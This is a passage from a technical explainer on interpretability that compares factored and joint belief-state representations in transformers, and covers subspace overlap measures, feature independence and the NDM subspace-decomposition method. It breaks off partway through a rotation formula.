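Three of the processes are copies of *Mess3*, which has three hidden states. At each step, a Mess3 process stays in the same state with probability 0.7 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.15 each. It then emits one of three symbols, with probability 0.6 for the symbol that matches the new state and 0.2 for each of the others. The remaining two processes are copies of *Bloch Walk*, which emits one of four symbols. A single quantum bit can generate Bloch Walk, although no finite set of hidden states can, and tracking two numbers is enough to predict it.

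The five symbols from each step together determine one token, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens. The network receives only the token's number, with no information about which symbols different tokens share, so it has to learn the processes from the order in which tokens occur. The main network has four layers, three attention heads per layer and a residual stream of width 120, and its training sequences are eight tokens long.

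An ideal predictor keeps track of a *predictive vector* η, which holds everything the past reveals about the future. For Mess3, this is the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. After a new symbol *x*, the vector becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1).

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state *i* moves to state *j* and emits *x*. The final 1 stands for a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the three states start equally likely, one symbol that matches the first state changes the vector to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and a second changes it to about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13). Every history leads to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state.

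For Mess3, these points form a fractal pattern. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in a transformer trained on a single Mess3 process. Using linear regression, they found a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations formed the same fractal. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which predictive vector belonged to which input. This experiment left open how a network trained on five processes would combine five such patterns.

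### 242 dimensions or 10

The answer depends on whether beliefs about the processes stay independent as tokens arrive. Shai and colleagues call a generator *conditionally independent* if its matrix for every token is a tensor product of one matrix per process:

T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T₅⁽ˣ⁾.

For processes with hidden states, this means the probability of emitting *x* while moving from one combination of states to another is a product of five numbers, one from each process. If the beliefs about the five processes' states are independent at the start, they stay independent after every token, so a factored representation loses no information.

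Conditionally independent processes can still influence each other, as long as the token reveals the influence. In one experiment, Shai and colleagues linked the five processes in a chain, where the symbol from one process sets the parameters of the next. An observer who sees the token knows which symbol each process emitted, so they can still update their belief about each process separately. If a process depended on the *hidden state* of the one before it, beliefs about the two would become correlated, and separate probabilities would no longer be enough to describe them.

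Each predictive vector has three numbers. A joint representation multiplies the five vectors together, which gives 3⁵ = 243 numbers that vary in 242 dimensions. A factored representation needs two dimensions for each of the five processes, or 10 in total.

The two representations have more in common than these totals suggest. One can write each predictive vector as its average plus a deviation from the average, and then multiply out the product of all five:

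| Number of deviations in the term | Number of such terms | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 × 8 = 80 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 × 16 = 80 |
| 5 | 1 | 32 |

The ten dimensions in the first row are the factored representation. The joint representation therefore contains the factored one and adds 232 dimensions for interactions between processes.

For this reason, several tests can't distinguish the two representations. Linear regression can recover the belief about each process from either one. The intrinsic dimension is 10 for both, since the ten factored numbers determine the other 232. Orthogonality doesn't separate them either, because the five planes in the first row are also mutually orthogonal in the joint representation. The representations do differ in linear dimension, so the dimension count is the main evidence in this experiment.

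### Isolating one process at a time

Shai and colleagues also measured each process separately, using vary-one data:

1. They fixed the symbol sequences of four processes and ran the network on many different sequences of the fifth.
2. They subtracted the average activation from this group. If the code is a sum of parts, this removes the contribution of the four fixed processes.
3. They repeated this for many settings of the four fixed processes and pooled the results.
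4. They ran principal component analysis on the pooled data. The leading *k* components span the candidate subspace for the fifth process.

In a factored representation, the vary-one data for each process span two dimensions. In a joint representation, the direction in which a process moves the activation depends on the beliefs about the other four, which span 3⁴ = 81 dimensions. The vary-one data for one process can therefore span up to 2 × 81 = 162 dimensions.

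This procedure works when the researcher can change one process without affecting the others, which isn't possible in the chain. For that case, Shai and colleagues instead describe fitting a linear regression from activations to predictive vectors and taking the directions the regression uses for each process.

They compared the candidate subspaces in two ways. One was to add up the effective dimensions of the five vary-one datasets and compare the sum with the effective dimension of all five datasets pooled. The other was to measure the *principal angles* between pairs of subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions orthogonal to the first pair, and so on. For subspaces A and B, the smaller of which has *k* dimensions, the overlap score is

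overlap(A, B) = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₖ) / k.

The score is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when the smaller one lies inside the larger. The cosines are the singular values of QₐᵀQ_b, where the columns of Qₐ and Q_b form orthonormal bases of the two subspaces.

### Results in transformers and recurrent networks

Before training, about 100 principal components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance at the last layer. This number fell below ten early in training, then settled at 11. The prediction was 10 for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one. The joint prediction is lower than the representation's full 242 dimensions because many of the interaction dimensions carry little variance. For the chain of dependent processes, the count was 10.

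The vary-one dimensions added up to 14, compared with 12 for the pooled vary-one data. Each Bloch Walk process needed four components, which leaves two for each Mess3 process. The overlap score for the leading two components of each process fell markedly during training in all ten pairs of processes. The score for later components didn't fall in the same way, but these held little of the variance. Projecting the activations onto the leading two components preserved most of the geometry of the predictive vectors.

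The network's token embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer, showed the same structure. The matrix of 432 token vectors of width 120 could have had 120 large singular values, but after training it had about 12. Identifying five symbols separately takes 12 dimensions, two for each three-way choice and three for each four-way choice. The network had therefore learned to build a token's vector from one part per symbol, even though it received only token numbers.

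The output layer may also explain why the pooled count is 12 and not 10. It computes a score for each token that is linear in the (normalized) activation. To predict accurately, this score must equal the logarithm of the token's probability, up to a constant. When the processes are independent, that probability is a product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five parts. The three Mess3 parts can each vary in two dimensions and the two Bloch Walk parts in three, for a total of 12.

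Shai and colleagues took their main measurements at the last layer, where any network that predicts well has to supply something close to a sum of parts. This weakens the result somewhat, because a network could in principle use interactions in its middle layers and discard them by the end. The embeddings are evidence against this possibility, but they encode only the current symbols, not beliefs accumulated over several tokens.

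The main network has 120 dimensions, so its dimension count couldn't have reached 135 under any code. The wider transformers, up to 480 dimensions wide, are a better test because they have room for the full joint representation. Their dimension counts still stayed close to the factored prediction. Lengthening the sequences from 8 tokens to 33 or 101 made no meaningful difference.

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state forward, gave less clear results. A simple recurrent network of width 32 needed about 10 components to explain 95 per cent of the variance, but one of width 64 needed about 16. In LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, the variance was already spread over more components at width 32. Networks of width 32 or 64 cannot have 135 components, so their low counts are weak evidence against the joint representation. A simple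 recurrent network of width 256 can, and it also ended up much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

### Noise that couples the processes

To test what happens when a factored representation loses information, Shai and colleagues replaced tokens at random with probability ε, using eight values of ε from 0 to 0.5. Replacing a token changes all five of its symbols together. If one symbol looks very unlikely, the whole token is probably noise, so an ideal observer should trust the other four less. Beliefs about the five processes then become correlated, and only a representation with interaction terms can represent this correlation.

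At every noise level, the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near ten for ε up to 0.05. At ε of 0.1 and above, they later spread over more dimensions, and the spread increased with the noise. Even at ε = 0.5, the variance was distributed more like the factored prediction than the joint one. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an *inductive bias* towards factored representations, meaning that training tends to produce them even when another representation would predict better.

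The early collapse is real, but a special tendency to factor isn't needed to explain it. The first-order terms probably account for most of the possible improvement in prediction, and gradient descent often learns the most useful parts of a solution first. A network learning a joint representation could therefore look factored early in training.

The later growth is also ambiguous. With noise, the probability of a token is roughly (1 − ε) times a product, plus a small constant, and the logarithm of this expression does not split into a sum of five parts. The last layer would then need extra dimensions even if the network kept its five beliefs entirely separate. Measuring the interaction terms directly, at layers before the last, would help show whether it does keep them separate.

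### What superposition theory predicts for these data

Simplex, the research organization behind the experiment, proposes that a network stores beliefs. It contrasts this account with the usual picture of superposition, in which a network compresses the sparse, orthogonal features of an imagined larger network. The five-factor experiment doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict separate dimensions for these data.

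Superposition is useful when features are rarely active and dimensions are scarce. Neither condition holds here, because all five processes emit a symbol at every step, so no factor is ever inactive, and the network has 120 dimensions to represent ten varying numbers. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that were always present had orthogonal directions.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated those experiments with 20 dimensions and found that 20 features received orthogonal directions at every level of sparsity. After 1,500 training steps, 82 per cent of the sparsest features appeared to share directions, but the overlap vanished when Bal trained for 8,000 steps. Overlap can therefore also be a sign of unfinished training. Bal's results for more features than dimensions are harder to use, because they give every always-active feature a dedicated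 dimension even with 160 features in 20 dimensions, which is impossible. Bal points out that the measure can also give a perfect score to a feature that the network has practically dropped.

Shi and colleagues describe a calculation for a simplified model with independent features, in which sharing a dimension can reduce the error only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance. It is 1.8 for a quantity spread evenly over a range, and 20 for a sparse one that is +1 or −1 on 5 per cent of inputs and 0 otherwise. Beliefs that shift with every token are probably closer to the evenly spread case. The threshold applies to that model's objective and may not carry over to a transformer.

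Spare dimensions don't guarantee separation either. Shi and colleagues also cite work in which random initialization put several features on the same neuron, although each could have had its own, and regularization kept them there. So the orthogonal planes are a real finding about training, but a supporter of superposition would also have expected them. To distinguish the two accounts, a test would need factors that are rarely active, and more of them than the network has room to separate.

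### Overlap that dimension counts miss

The exact dimensions of two subspaces add up whenever the subspaces share only the origin, even if they are not orthogonal, as in the tilted version of code F. Shai and colleagues nevertheless treat dimensions that add up as a sign of orthogonality.

The 95 per cent criterion detects overlap only when it is large. Suppose two factors each vary along a line, with equal variance, and the lines meet at an angle θ. The two principal components of the pooled data explain (1 + cos θ)/2 and (1 − cos θ)/2 of the variance. The effective dimension falls from 2 to 1 only when the first share reaches 0.95, which requires cos θ ≥ 0.9, or an angle below about 26 degrees. For two equally used planes with both principal angles equal to θ, the effective dimension falls from 4 to 3 at about 37 degrees, where the overlap score is already 0.64.

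The criterion can also indicate overlap where there is none. If two orthogonal factors each have variances of 94 and 6 along their two directions, each needs two components to reach 95 per cent, so the separate counts sum to 4. The pooled data have variances of 94, 94, 6 and 6, so three components are enough, since they hold 97 per cent. The gap between 14 and 12 in the five-factor experiment could therefore occur with exactly orthogonal factors, and the two numbers could have matched despite considerable overlap.

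The four-dimensional codes for coloured shapes show how the two measures work together. The table also includes the tilted version of code F, in which both principal angles between the colour and shape planes are 60 degrees.

| Code | Sum of vary-one dimensions | Pooled dimensions | Overlap score | Average score for random subspaces of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (factored) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 | 0 | ½ |
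| F, tilted | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 | ¼ | ½ |
| S (superposed) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 | ⅔ | ¾ |
| C (combination, typical case) | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Only the overlap score detects the tilt. In code S, colour and shape share axes 2 and 3, so two of the three principal angles are zero and the score is ⅔. That is the lowest possible score for two three-dimensional subspaces of a four-dimensional space, since they must share at least a plane. Random subspaces would score higher on average, even though ⅔ sounds like heavy overlap.

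### The chance level of the overlap score

The last column of the table follows from the fact that a random unit vector in *d* dimensions has, on average, a share *k*/*d* of its squared length inside any fixed *k*-dimensional subspace. The overlap score averages this share over *k* orthogonal directions, so two random *k*-dimensional subspaces have an expected score of *k*/*d*. *Keep It CALM* (2026), which applies the score to text embeddings in image generators, states the same chance level.

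In wide networks this number is tiny. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports an average angle of 88.7 degrees between random low-dimensional subspaces of a residual stream about 4,000 wide. Subspaces are therefore nearly orthogonal by default, and a low score is meaningful only when compared with chance.

A low raw overlap can make two subspaces look nearly independent even when it is far above chance. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one in a language model with a residual stream of width 5,120. The four-dimensional subspaces from four unrelated domains had an average overlap of 0.513, against a chance level of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. An eight-dimensional persona subspace had an overlap of only 0.182 with a subspace for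 writing style. Nadaf concludes that most of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace, but the two are far from orthogonal because their overlap is more than a hundred times the chance level.

For two planes in the five-factor network, the overlap expected by chance is 2/120, or about 0.017, and in the widest version it is 2/480, or about 0.004. Shai and colleagues compared their scores with those of untrained networks rather than with chance, and in untrained networks the overlap is substantial. This is probably because an untrained network gives every token an unrelated random vector. Changing any one of the five processes then replaces one random vector with another, and these changes spread over much the same directions for every process. An untrained network therefore has a combination code, much like code C, and the fall in overlap shows that training moves the network away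 from this kind of code.

Five planes placed at random in 120 dimensions would also span ten dimensions, with an average overlap of about 0.017, so the fall doesn't show that training makes the planes more orthogonal than chance would. The score would have to be reliably below *k*/*d*, the overlap expected by chance, to show that. This is feasible at a width of 120, but at a width of 5,120 it would mean telling 0.0008 from zero, and errors in estimating the subspaces could easily be larger than that.

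### Overlapping planes in pretrained models

Researchers can also study known factors in ordinary language models by building the factors into the text. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. The two factors are the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic change. For each factor, Zhang and Marin-Llobet averaged the middle-layer activations of ten pretrained models at each of three values, model by model, and took the plane through the three averages.

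The two planes weren't orthogonal. The smaller principal angle between them averaged 53.9 degrees, compared with 79.7 degrees for unrelated planes in the same 100-dimensional space. The overlap score was therefore at least about 0.17, compared with 0.02 by chance. A dimension count would probably have missed this, since 54 degrees is well above the angles at which overlap affects the count under the 95 per cent criterion. Much of the overlap came from a single shared direction. When Zhang and Marin-Llobet removed it, the angle between the remaining directions rose to 78.3 degrees. A shared direction makes sense because both factors measure the time since something changed.

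The code was still nearly additive. Zhang and Marin-Llobet fitted the average activation for each of the nine combinations of language and topic as a language vector plus a topic vector. Interactions between the two factors accounted for 10.1 per cent of the variance among the nine averages. In a perfectly additive code, noise alone would produce 5.2 per cent, while shuffling the labels gave about 50 per cent.

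Removing one factor's plane also had little effect on decoding the other factor. Removing the language plane reduced a newly trained linear decoder's above-chance accuracy on language by 84 per cent, while removing the topic plane reduced it by only 1.6 per cent. Topic was harder to decode to begin with. Above-chance accuracy on topic fell by 57 per cent without the topic plane and by 2.8 per cent without the language plane.

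This result is compatible with the overlap. Removing a plane leaves about 80 per cent of the length of a vector at 54 degrees to it, and a new decoder can scale up what is left. With a retrained decoder, the test therefore checks for directions that two factors share completely, much like the comparison of summed and pooled dimensions. A later layer of the original model has fixed weights, so it can't adjust in this way.

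### Orthogonal factors, shared attention heads

Separate subspaces also don't imply separate computations. An attention head adds a weighted sum of transformed activations from earlier positions to the activation at the current one. If a layer's three heads update five factors, at least one head must update more than one factor.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies attention heads in transformers trained on the same kind of factored sequences. Correct prediction determines only the heads' total contribution to each factor's subspace, which can be divided among them in many ways. Some heads specialized in one factor, some combined with other heads to update a single factor, and some contributed to several factors. The arrangement depended on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training. The paper recovers the update for one factor by combining each head's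 attention weights with the part of its output in that factor's subspace.

Disabling a head that updates one factor may therefore disrupt several others, even if their subspaces are perfectly orthogonal.

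## Whether two factors vary independently

A factored code is guaranteed to preserve all information only when beliefs about the factors are independent. Shai and colleagues built that independence into their five processes, but many factors in ordinary text are correlated, so researchers have to check for it. The results are easy to misread because "independent" can refer to the data, the activations or the network's behaviour.

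### Three meanings of "independent"

*Data independence* means that knowing one factor's value in an input doesn't help to predict the other's. Colour and shape are independent if all sixteen coloured shapes are equally common. Uncorrelated factors can still be dependent. For points spread evenly around a circle, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated, but each determines the other except for its sign.

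*Coordinate independence* means that the part of an activation in one subspace carries no information about the part in another. The usual measure is mutual information,

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

which is zero exactly when *a* and *b* are independent. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

*Causal independence* means that changing what the network stores about one factor leaves its answers about the other unchanged.

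Code S shows that two factors can be independent in the data even when the coordinates that represent them are not. Suppose all sixteen objects are equally common. The colour and shape subspaces both include axes 2 and 3, and those two coordinates together identify every object. The two subspaces therefore share 4 bits of information, the most possible with sixteen objects.

Coordinate independence doesn't guarantee causal independence either. With the same balanced inputs, the colour and shape planes of code F share no information. But suppose most red objects in the training data were circles, and a later layer learned to raise the score for "circle" whenever the colour plane indicates red. Changing a blue star to red could then make the network output "circle", even though the shape plane still encodes a star.

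In the language model Llama2-7B, too, the correlation between two attributes did not reliably predict whether they could be separated. In *RAVEL*, a benchmark for separating attributes, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained subspaces for six attributes of cities. They tested each subspace with an *interchange intervention*, which replaces the part of one city's activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of another city's. Latitude and longitude were less correlated than country and continent, yet swapping the latitude subspace also affected longitude, even when training penalized such side effects. Language and continent could be separated, although they are clearly related in the real world.

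An average score can hide this kind of failure. In the best method's results for latitude, answers about the other five attributes stayed correct after 91 per cent of swaps on average, which is consistent with longitude changing after 43 per cent of them.

Researchers sometimes infer independence from orthogonality. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) fitted linear probes for the horizontal and vertical position of a point on a grid, found their directions nearly orthogonal, and concluded that the model represents the two coordinates independently. Near-orthogonality is weak evidence of independence, since random directions in a wide network are nearly orthogonal too. Probe directions may also differ from the directions in which the network stores the features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a feature's probe direction and storage direction can be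 almost orthogonal, unless their lengths are restricted.

### Reducible and irreducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, use independence to decide whether a multi-dimensional feature is one thing or several. They define a feature as a function **f** that assigns a point in *d* dimensions to each input on which the feature is active. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation R and shift c split its coordinates into two groups, Rf + c = (a, b), that meet at least one of these conditions:

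- **Separable:** p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), so the two groups are independent.
- **Mixture:** p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with w between 0 and 1. On a share *w* of the inputs, *b* is exactly zero, and the two parts of the distribution don't overlap.

A feature is *irreducible* if it is neither separable nor a mixture under any rotation. Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature, and a code with a separate direction for each dog breed as an example of a mixture.

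Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so two indices measure how close they come. The *separability index* is the lowest mutual information that any rotation can achieve:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin band:

M(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ), with ε = 0.1.

An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. For two-dimensional features, Engels and colleagues estimate S by trying 1,000 rotations and counting points in a grid of 40 by 40 cells. They find the best band by gradient descent.

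Seven equally common points, evenly spaced on a ring, have an S of 1.95 bits and an M of 2/7, or about 0.29. A line can pass through any two points, so M is at least 2/*n* for any *n* equally common points, which makes it harder for concepts with few values to qualify as irreducible. Under the strict definition, every finite set of points is a mixture, including the weekdays, so a concept with seven values can count as irreducible only under the softened indices.

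Another difficulty is that S and M depend on the sample of inputs as well as on the code. The colours in code F sit at the corners of a square, so when they are equally common, axes 1 and 2 are independent and S is zero. By this definition, colour is two unrelated yes-or-no features rather than one feature. But if 45 per cent of the objects are red, 45 per cent yellow, 5 per cent green and 5 per cent blue, S rises to 0.47 bits and M rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although the network's vectors haven't changed.

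### Weekdays, months and other clusters

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped about 25,000 dictionary directions from layer 7 of the early language model GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters by angle. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its directions alone, computed both indices on planes spanned by neighbouring principal components, and averaged the results.

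The weekday cluster ranked 9th by S × (1 − M), the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. In all three, the values form a ring in calendar order. Ranking each cluster by the better of its positions on the two separate indices put them 8th, 12th and 105th, in that order.

These ranks support the indices less than they seem to, because Engels and colleagues had already found the three rings by eye while looking through about 500 clusters. The ranks show that the indices mostly match a human's impression of a ring. Several clusters that ranked higher have no clear interpretation. In the larger model Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 clusters and found weekdays and months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. They say they don't know why there weren't more, and they acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical. Their interventions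 on the weekday ring are separate evidence.

Estimation error can also make independent factors look dependent. If two independent coordinates fill all 1,600 grid cells evenly, a sample of 10,000 points gives a mutual information of about 0.11 bits instead of zero, and smaller samples give more. Clusters that are rarely active can therefore look less separable than they are. In higher dimensions, the choice of estimator can change the conclusion. *Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech* (2026) found less than 0.15 nats (0.22 bits) of mutual information between different aspects of speech, where earlier work had reported 0.69 to 1.96 nats. It attributes the difference to estimators that can be biased or unstable in many dimensions.

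### Three hard cases

Latitude and longitude are less separable in practice than in the textbook example, because cities aren't spread evenly over the globe. Manhattan is an extreme case. The island slants about 29 degrees from north, so the latitude and longitude of its intersections are strongly correlated, while positions along and across the island are much less correlated. S is the minimum over rotations, so the axes that give this minimum would be close to those of the island. A low S shows that some pair of coordinates is nearly independent, but that pair may not be the one the researcher has in mind or the one the network uses.

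*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) recovered the latitude and longitude of Manhattan intersections from a trained model, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.988 for each. An untrained model of the same design gave 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, so a search for structure needs an untrained model as a control.

A subspace that predicts latitude may also encode other properties. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examined static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector. The names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places were closer to American universities. A place name's similarity to a single word correlated with one of the place's coordinates at up to 0.45. If Llama2-7B's latitude subspace partly encodes the region of the world, swapping it would also change longitude, which could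 explain the side effect Huang and colleagues found.

Suppose colour and shape always occur together, so that a network with code F is shown only red circles, green squares, blue triangles and yellow stars. The four activations lie in a single plane, and the colour and shape planes share 2 bits of information, the maximum possible. No statistic computed from these activations can show that colour and shape have separate planes. An intervention still can, by replacing red's part of the activation for a red circle with green's and checking whether the network describes a green circle.

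Sometimes one factor logically determines the other, as a city's country determines its continent. An edit that moves Paris to Asia but keeps it in France describes an impossible state. If the network also changes the country, it may be making a sensible inference from separately stored facts, so the side effect doesn't prove that country and continent share a subspace.

Suppose two features are never active together. One lies on the horizontal axis of a plane and the other on the vertical axis, their strengths vary, and each is active on half the inputs. S is 1 bit, because a zero on one axis implies a nonzero value on the other, so the plane looks like a single feature if judged by S alone. M corrects this, because half the points lie exactly on each axis, which makes M at least 0.5. For three equally common features at 120 degrees to one another, however, M is only guaranteed to be at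 least ⅓, barely above the 0.29 of the weekday points.

### Designing the inputs

The simplest way to avoid accidental correlations is to use every combination of values equally often. With many concepts this requires many inputs, but a smaller set can still balance every *pair* of concepts. For five concepts with three values each, 18 well-chosen inputs out of the 243 combinations are enough. Such a set can't rule out dependence that involves three or more concepts at once.

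The values of each concept should also be equally frequent, since the four-colour example shows how much frequencies alone can change S and M. Interventions need balanced questions too. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, arranges its prompts about cities so that half the questions concern the attribute that the intervention targets, which means only half the interventions should change the answer. Without this balance, a method could score well by changing every answer or none.

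Code F shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose each colour has one matching shape, and all colours and all shapes are equally common. The middle column of the table describes a sample in which 88 per cent of the objects have the matching shape and 4 per cent have each of the other shapes.

| Measure | Balanced sample | 88 per cent matched | Always matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled effective dimension | 4 | 3 | 2 |
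| Mutual information between the true colour and shape planes | 0 bits | 1.28 bits | 2 bits |
| Best accuracy when guessing shape from the colour plane | 25% | 88% | 100% |
| Overlap score of planes fitted to the average activation for each value | 0 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Shape answers left intact by swapping the true colour plane | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The code is the same in every column, and the last row assumes that later layers read shape only from the shape plane. The intervention gives the right result in every column, but only with the true colour plane, which a researcher would have to find first. At 88 per cent, the average activation for red objects also contains most of the vector for a circle. If a researcher uses the plane fitted to such averages to change a red circle to yellow, the colour coordinates move from 1 to −0.17 instead of −1, and the shape coordinates fall from 1 to 0.01,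 nearly erasing the shape. Vary-one data avoid this error, but they require combinations that break the correlation.

Researchers can make one factor vary independently of the others by rewriting text. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a collection of restaurant reviews in which people rewrote some reviews to change the opinion on one aspect, such as the food, while leaving the others alone. The paper also gives a correction for text that nobody can rewrite. In its example, one axis stores whether a verb is singular or plural and another stores which verb it is. Only two words occur, "goes" 70 per cent of the time and "walk" 30 per cent. Erasing the number axis is the correct way to remove number, but 0.88 bits of information about number remain because the choice of verb reveals it. Removing that information too would require erasing the verb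 as well.

Their solution is to combine the part of one activation that lies inside the concept's subspace with the part of another, independently drawn activation that lies outside it. In this recombined sample, the verb no longer predicts the number, and correct erasure leaves zero bits of information about the number. For verb number in a large version of GPT-2, erasing one direction removed 69 per cent of the information by the ordinary measure and 78 per cent by the corrected one. For the restaurant reviews, the ordinary figure was typically far lower than the corrected one. The correction imposes independence instead of testing for it, and it relies on combinations that the network may never produce.

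### Neighbour distance minimization

The methods so far start from a named concept or a cluster of features. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, start from activations alone and divide the whole space into subspaces that are as independent as possible. Their method, *neighbour distance minimization* (NDM), has four steps:

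1. Rotate each activation hₙ with an orthogonal matrix R and cut the result into blocks of coordinates, ĥₙ⁽¹⁾ to ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾. For GPT-2 small, each block starts with 32 dimensions.
2. Within each block *s*, find the nearest neighbour n* of every activation *n*.
3. Adjust R to minimize the distances to these neighbours, (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖, subject to RᵀR = I.
4. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks and divide it by their combined dimension. Merge pairs that exceed a threshold, and stop when none do.

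The distances stand in for entropy. A block that mixes two unrelated concepts needs a position for every combination of their values, so its points are more spread out and neighbours are further apart. The dependence among all the blocks is their *total correlation*,

C = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₛ) − H(X₁, …, Xₛ),

where H is entropy. Rotation doesn't change the last term, so reducing the entropy of the blocks reduces their dependence. The link to the objective is loose, because the standard nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy uses the logarithms of the distances, and NDM adds up the distances themselves. Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic and found that including the logarithm didn't help.

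The first tests of NDM used small networks with known structure, similar to those of Elhage and colleagues. In one, 40 features form two groups of 20. At most one feature per group is active at a time, and the groups vary independently. A network trained to compress these features into 12 dimensions overlapped features within each group but kept the two groups orthogonal. NDM recovered the groups almost perfectly, as two blocks of six dimensions. It also found the right number of blocks for four groups in 12 dimensions. With 400 features in four groups and 64 dimensions, it returned five blocks instead of four, one of them with only two dimensions, because it had found an imperfect rotation.

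In some networks, the groups began to overlap when each was inactive 75 per cent of the time, and two of the four groups shared directions when there were only 10 dimensions. Huang and Hahn ran NDM only on networks with clear orthogonal structure, so these tests don't show what it returns without that structure.

The test of NDM on GPT-2 small used five cases in which earlier research had established what information a layer must contain, such as the previous word or the starting year of a war. Each case involved swapping one block at a time between inputs that differed in that information. A Gini coefficient measured how concentrated the effects were, from 0 when they were spread evenly across blocks to near 1 when one block had nearly all the effect. The coefficient averaged 0.71 for NDM's blocks, 0.56 for blocks built from clusters of autoencoder features, at most 0.38 for principal components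 and 0.21 for random rotations. In the case about years, swapping one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, while no other block lowered it by more than 6.

They also applied NDM to two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. The prompts contained a false statement that Max Planck had won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a question about Planck's field. In Qwen, one block affected only the model's use of what it had learned in training, and another affected only its use of the false statement. Other ways of dividing the space tended to give blocks that affected both.

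### Whether a search for independence is evidence

NDM also lowered the estimated mutual information between blocks in these models, but it is designed to do that. Any normally distributed data splits into independent blocks along its principal components, whether or not it encodes any concepts. The interventions are much better evidence, because NDM never uses the network's answers to choose a rotation.

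The score of 0.71 is probably somewhat optimistic, because Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings, with averages from 0.52 to 0.71, and chose the best on the same five tests that they reported. The autoencoder baseline also had the best of its settings, so the comparison is reasonably fair. A larger concern is that the partition depends on the text. With the same settings, the score was 0.61 when the activations came from OpenWebText, a collection similar to GPT-2's training data. If the blocks were simply a property of the network, changing the text should matter less.

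Independence is also an imperfect guide to how a network divides its concepts. On balanced inputs, all four axes of code F are independent, so there is no basis for pairing axis 1 with axis 2 instead of axis 3, and NDM could not recover the colour and shape planes. NDM might also merge correlated concepts that the network stores separately. Partly for this reason, Huang and Hahn avoided testing whether it separates a city's country from its continent, which have high mutual information.

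Huang and Hahn liken each of their groups to one irreducible feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues, but the definitions conflict. Engels and colleagues count features that never occur together as a mixture, which is reducible, while Huang and Hahn treat them as the possible values of one variable. Huang and Hahn therefore expect superposition within a group and only need different groups to be orthogonal to each other.

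The blocks in GPT-2 are large enough to hide a great deal of superposition. NDM divided the 768 dimensions of the activations after the fifth layer into 11 blocks. Separate blocks encoded the position in the text, the previous word and the general topic, but five blocks, totalling 512 dimensions, encoded slightly different aspects of the last few words. With only 11 blocks, many concepts must share one, and their directions may overlap inside it.

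## Rotating a concept's value inside its subspace

Swapping a block of coordinates between two inputs, as Huang and Hahn did, can show that the block holds a concept. But a swap copies the whole value, so it works however the values are arranged, whereas a rotation tests the arrangement. If a network stores the weekdays on a ring, rotating the ring by a seventh of a turn should change Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. This one operation covers all seven days, needs no second input and should leave the activation's other content unchanged.

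### The rotation formula

Let h be an activation, μ the average activation over the inputs, and B a matrix whose *k* columns are orthogonal directions of length 1 that span the concept's subspace. A rotation takes three steps:

1. Find the coordinates of the centred activation in the subspace, a = Bᵀ(h − μ).
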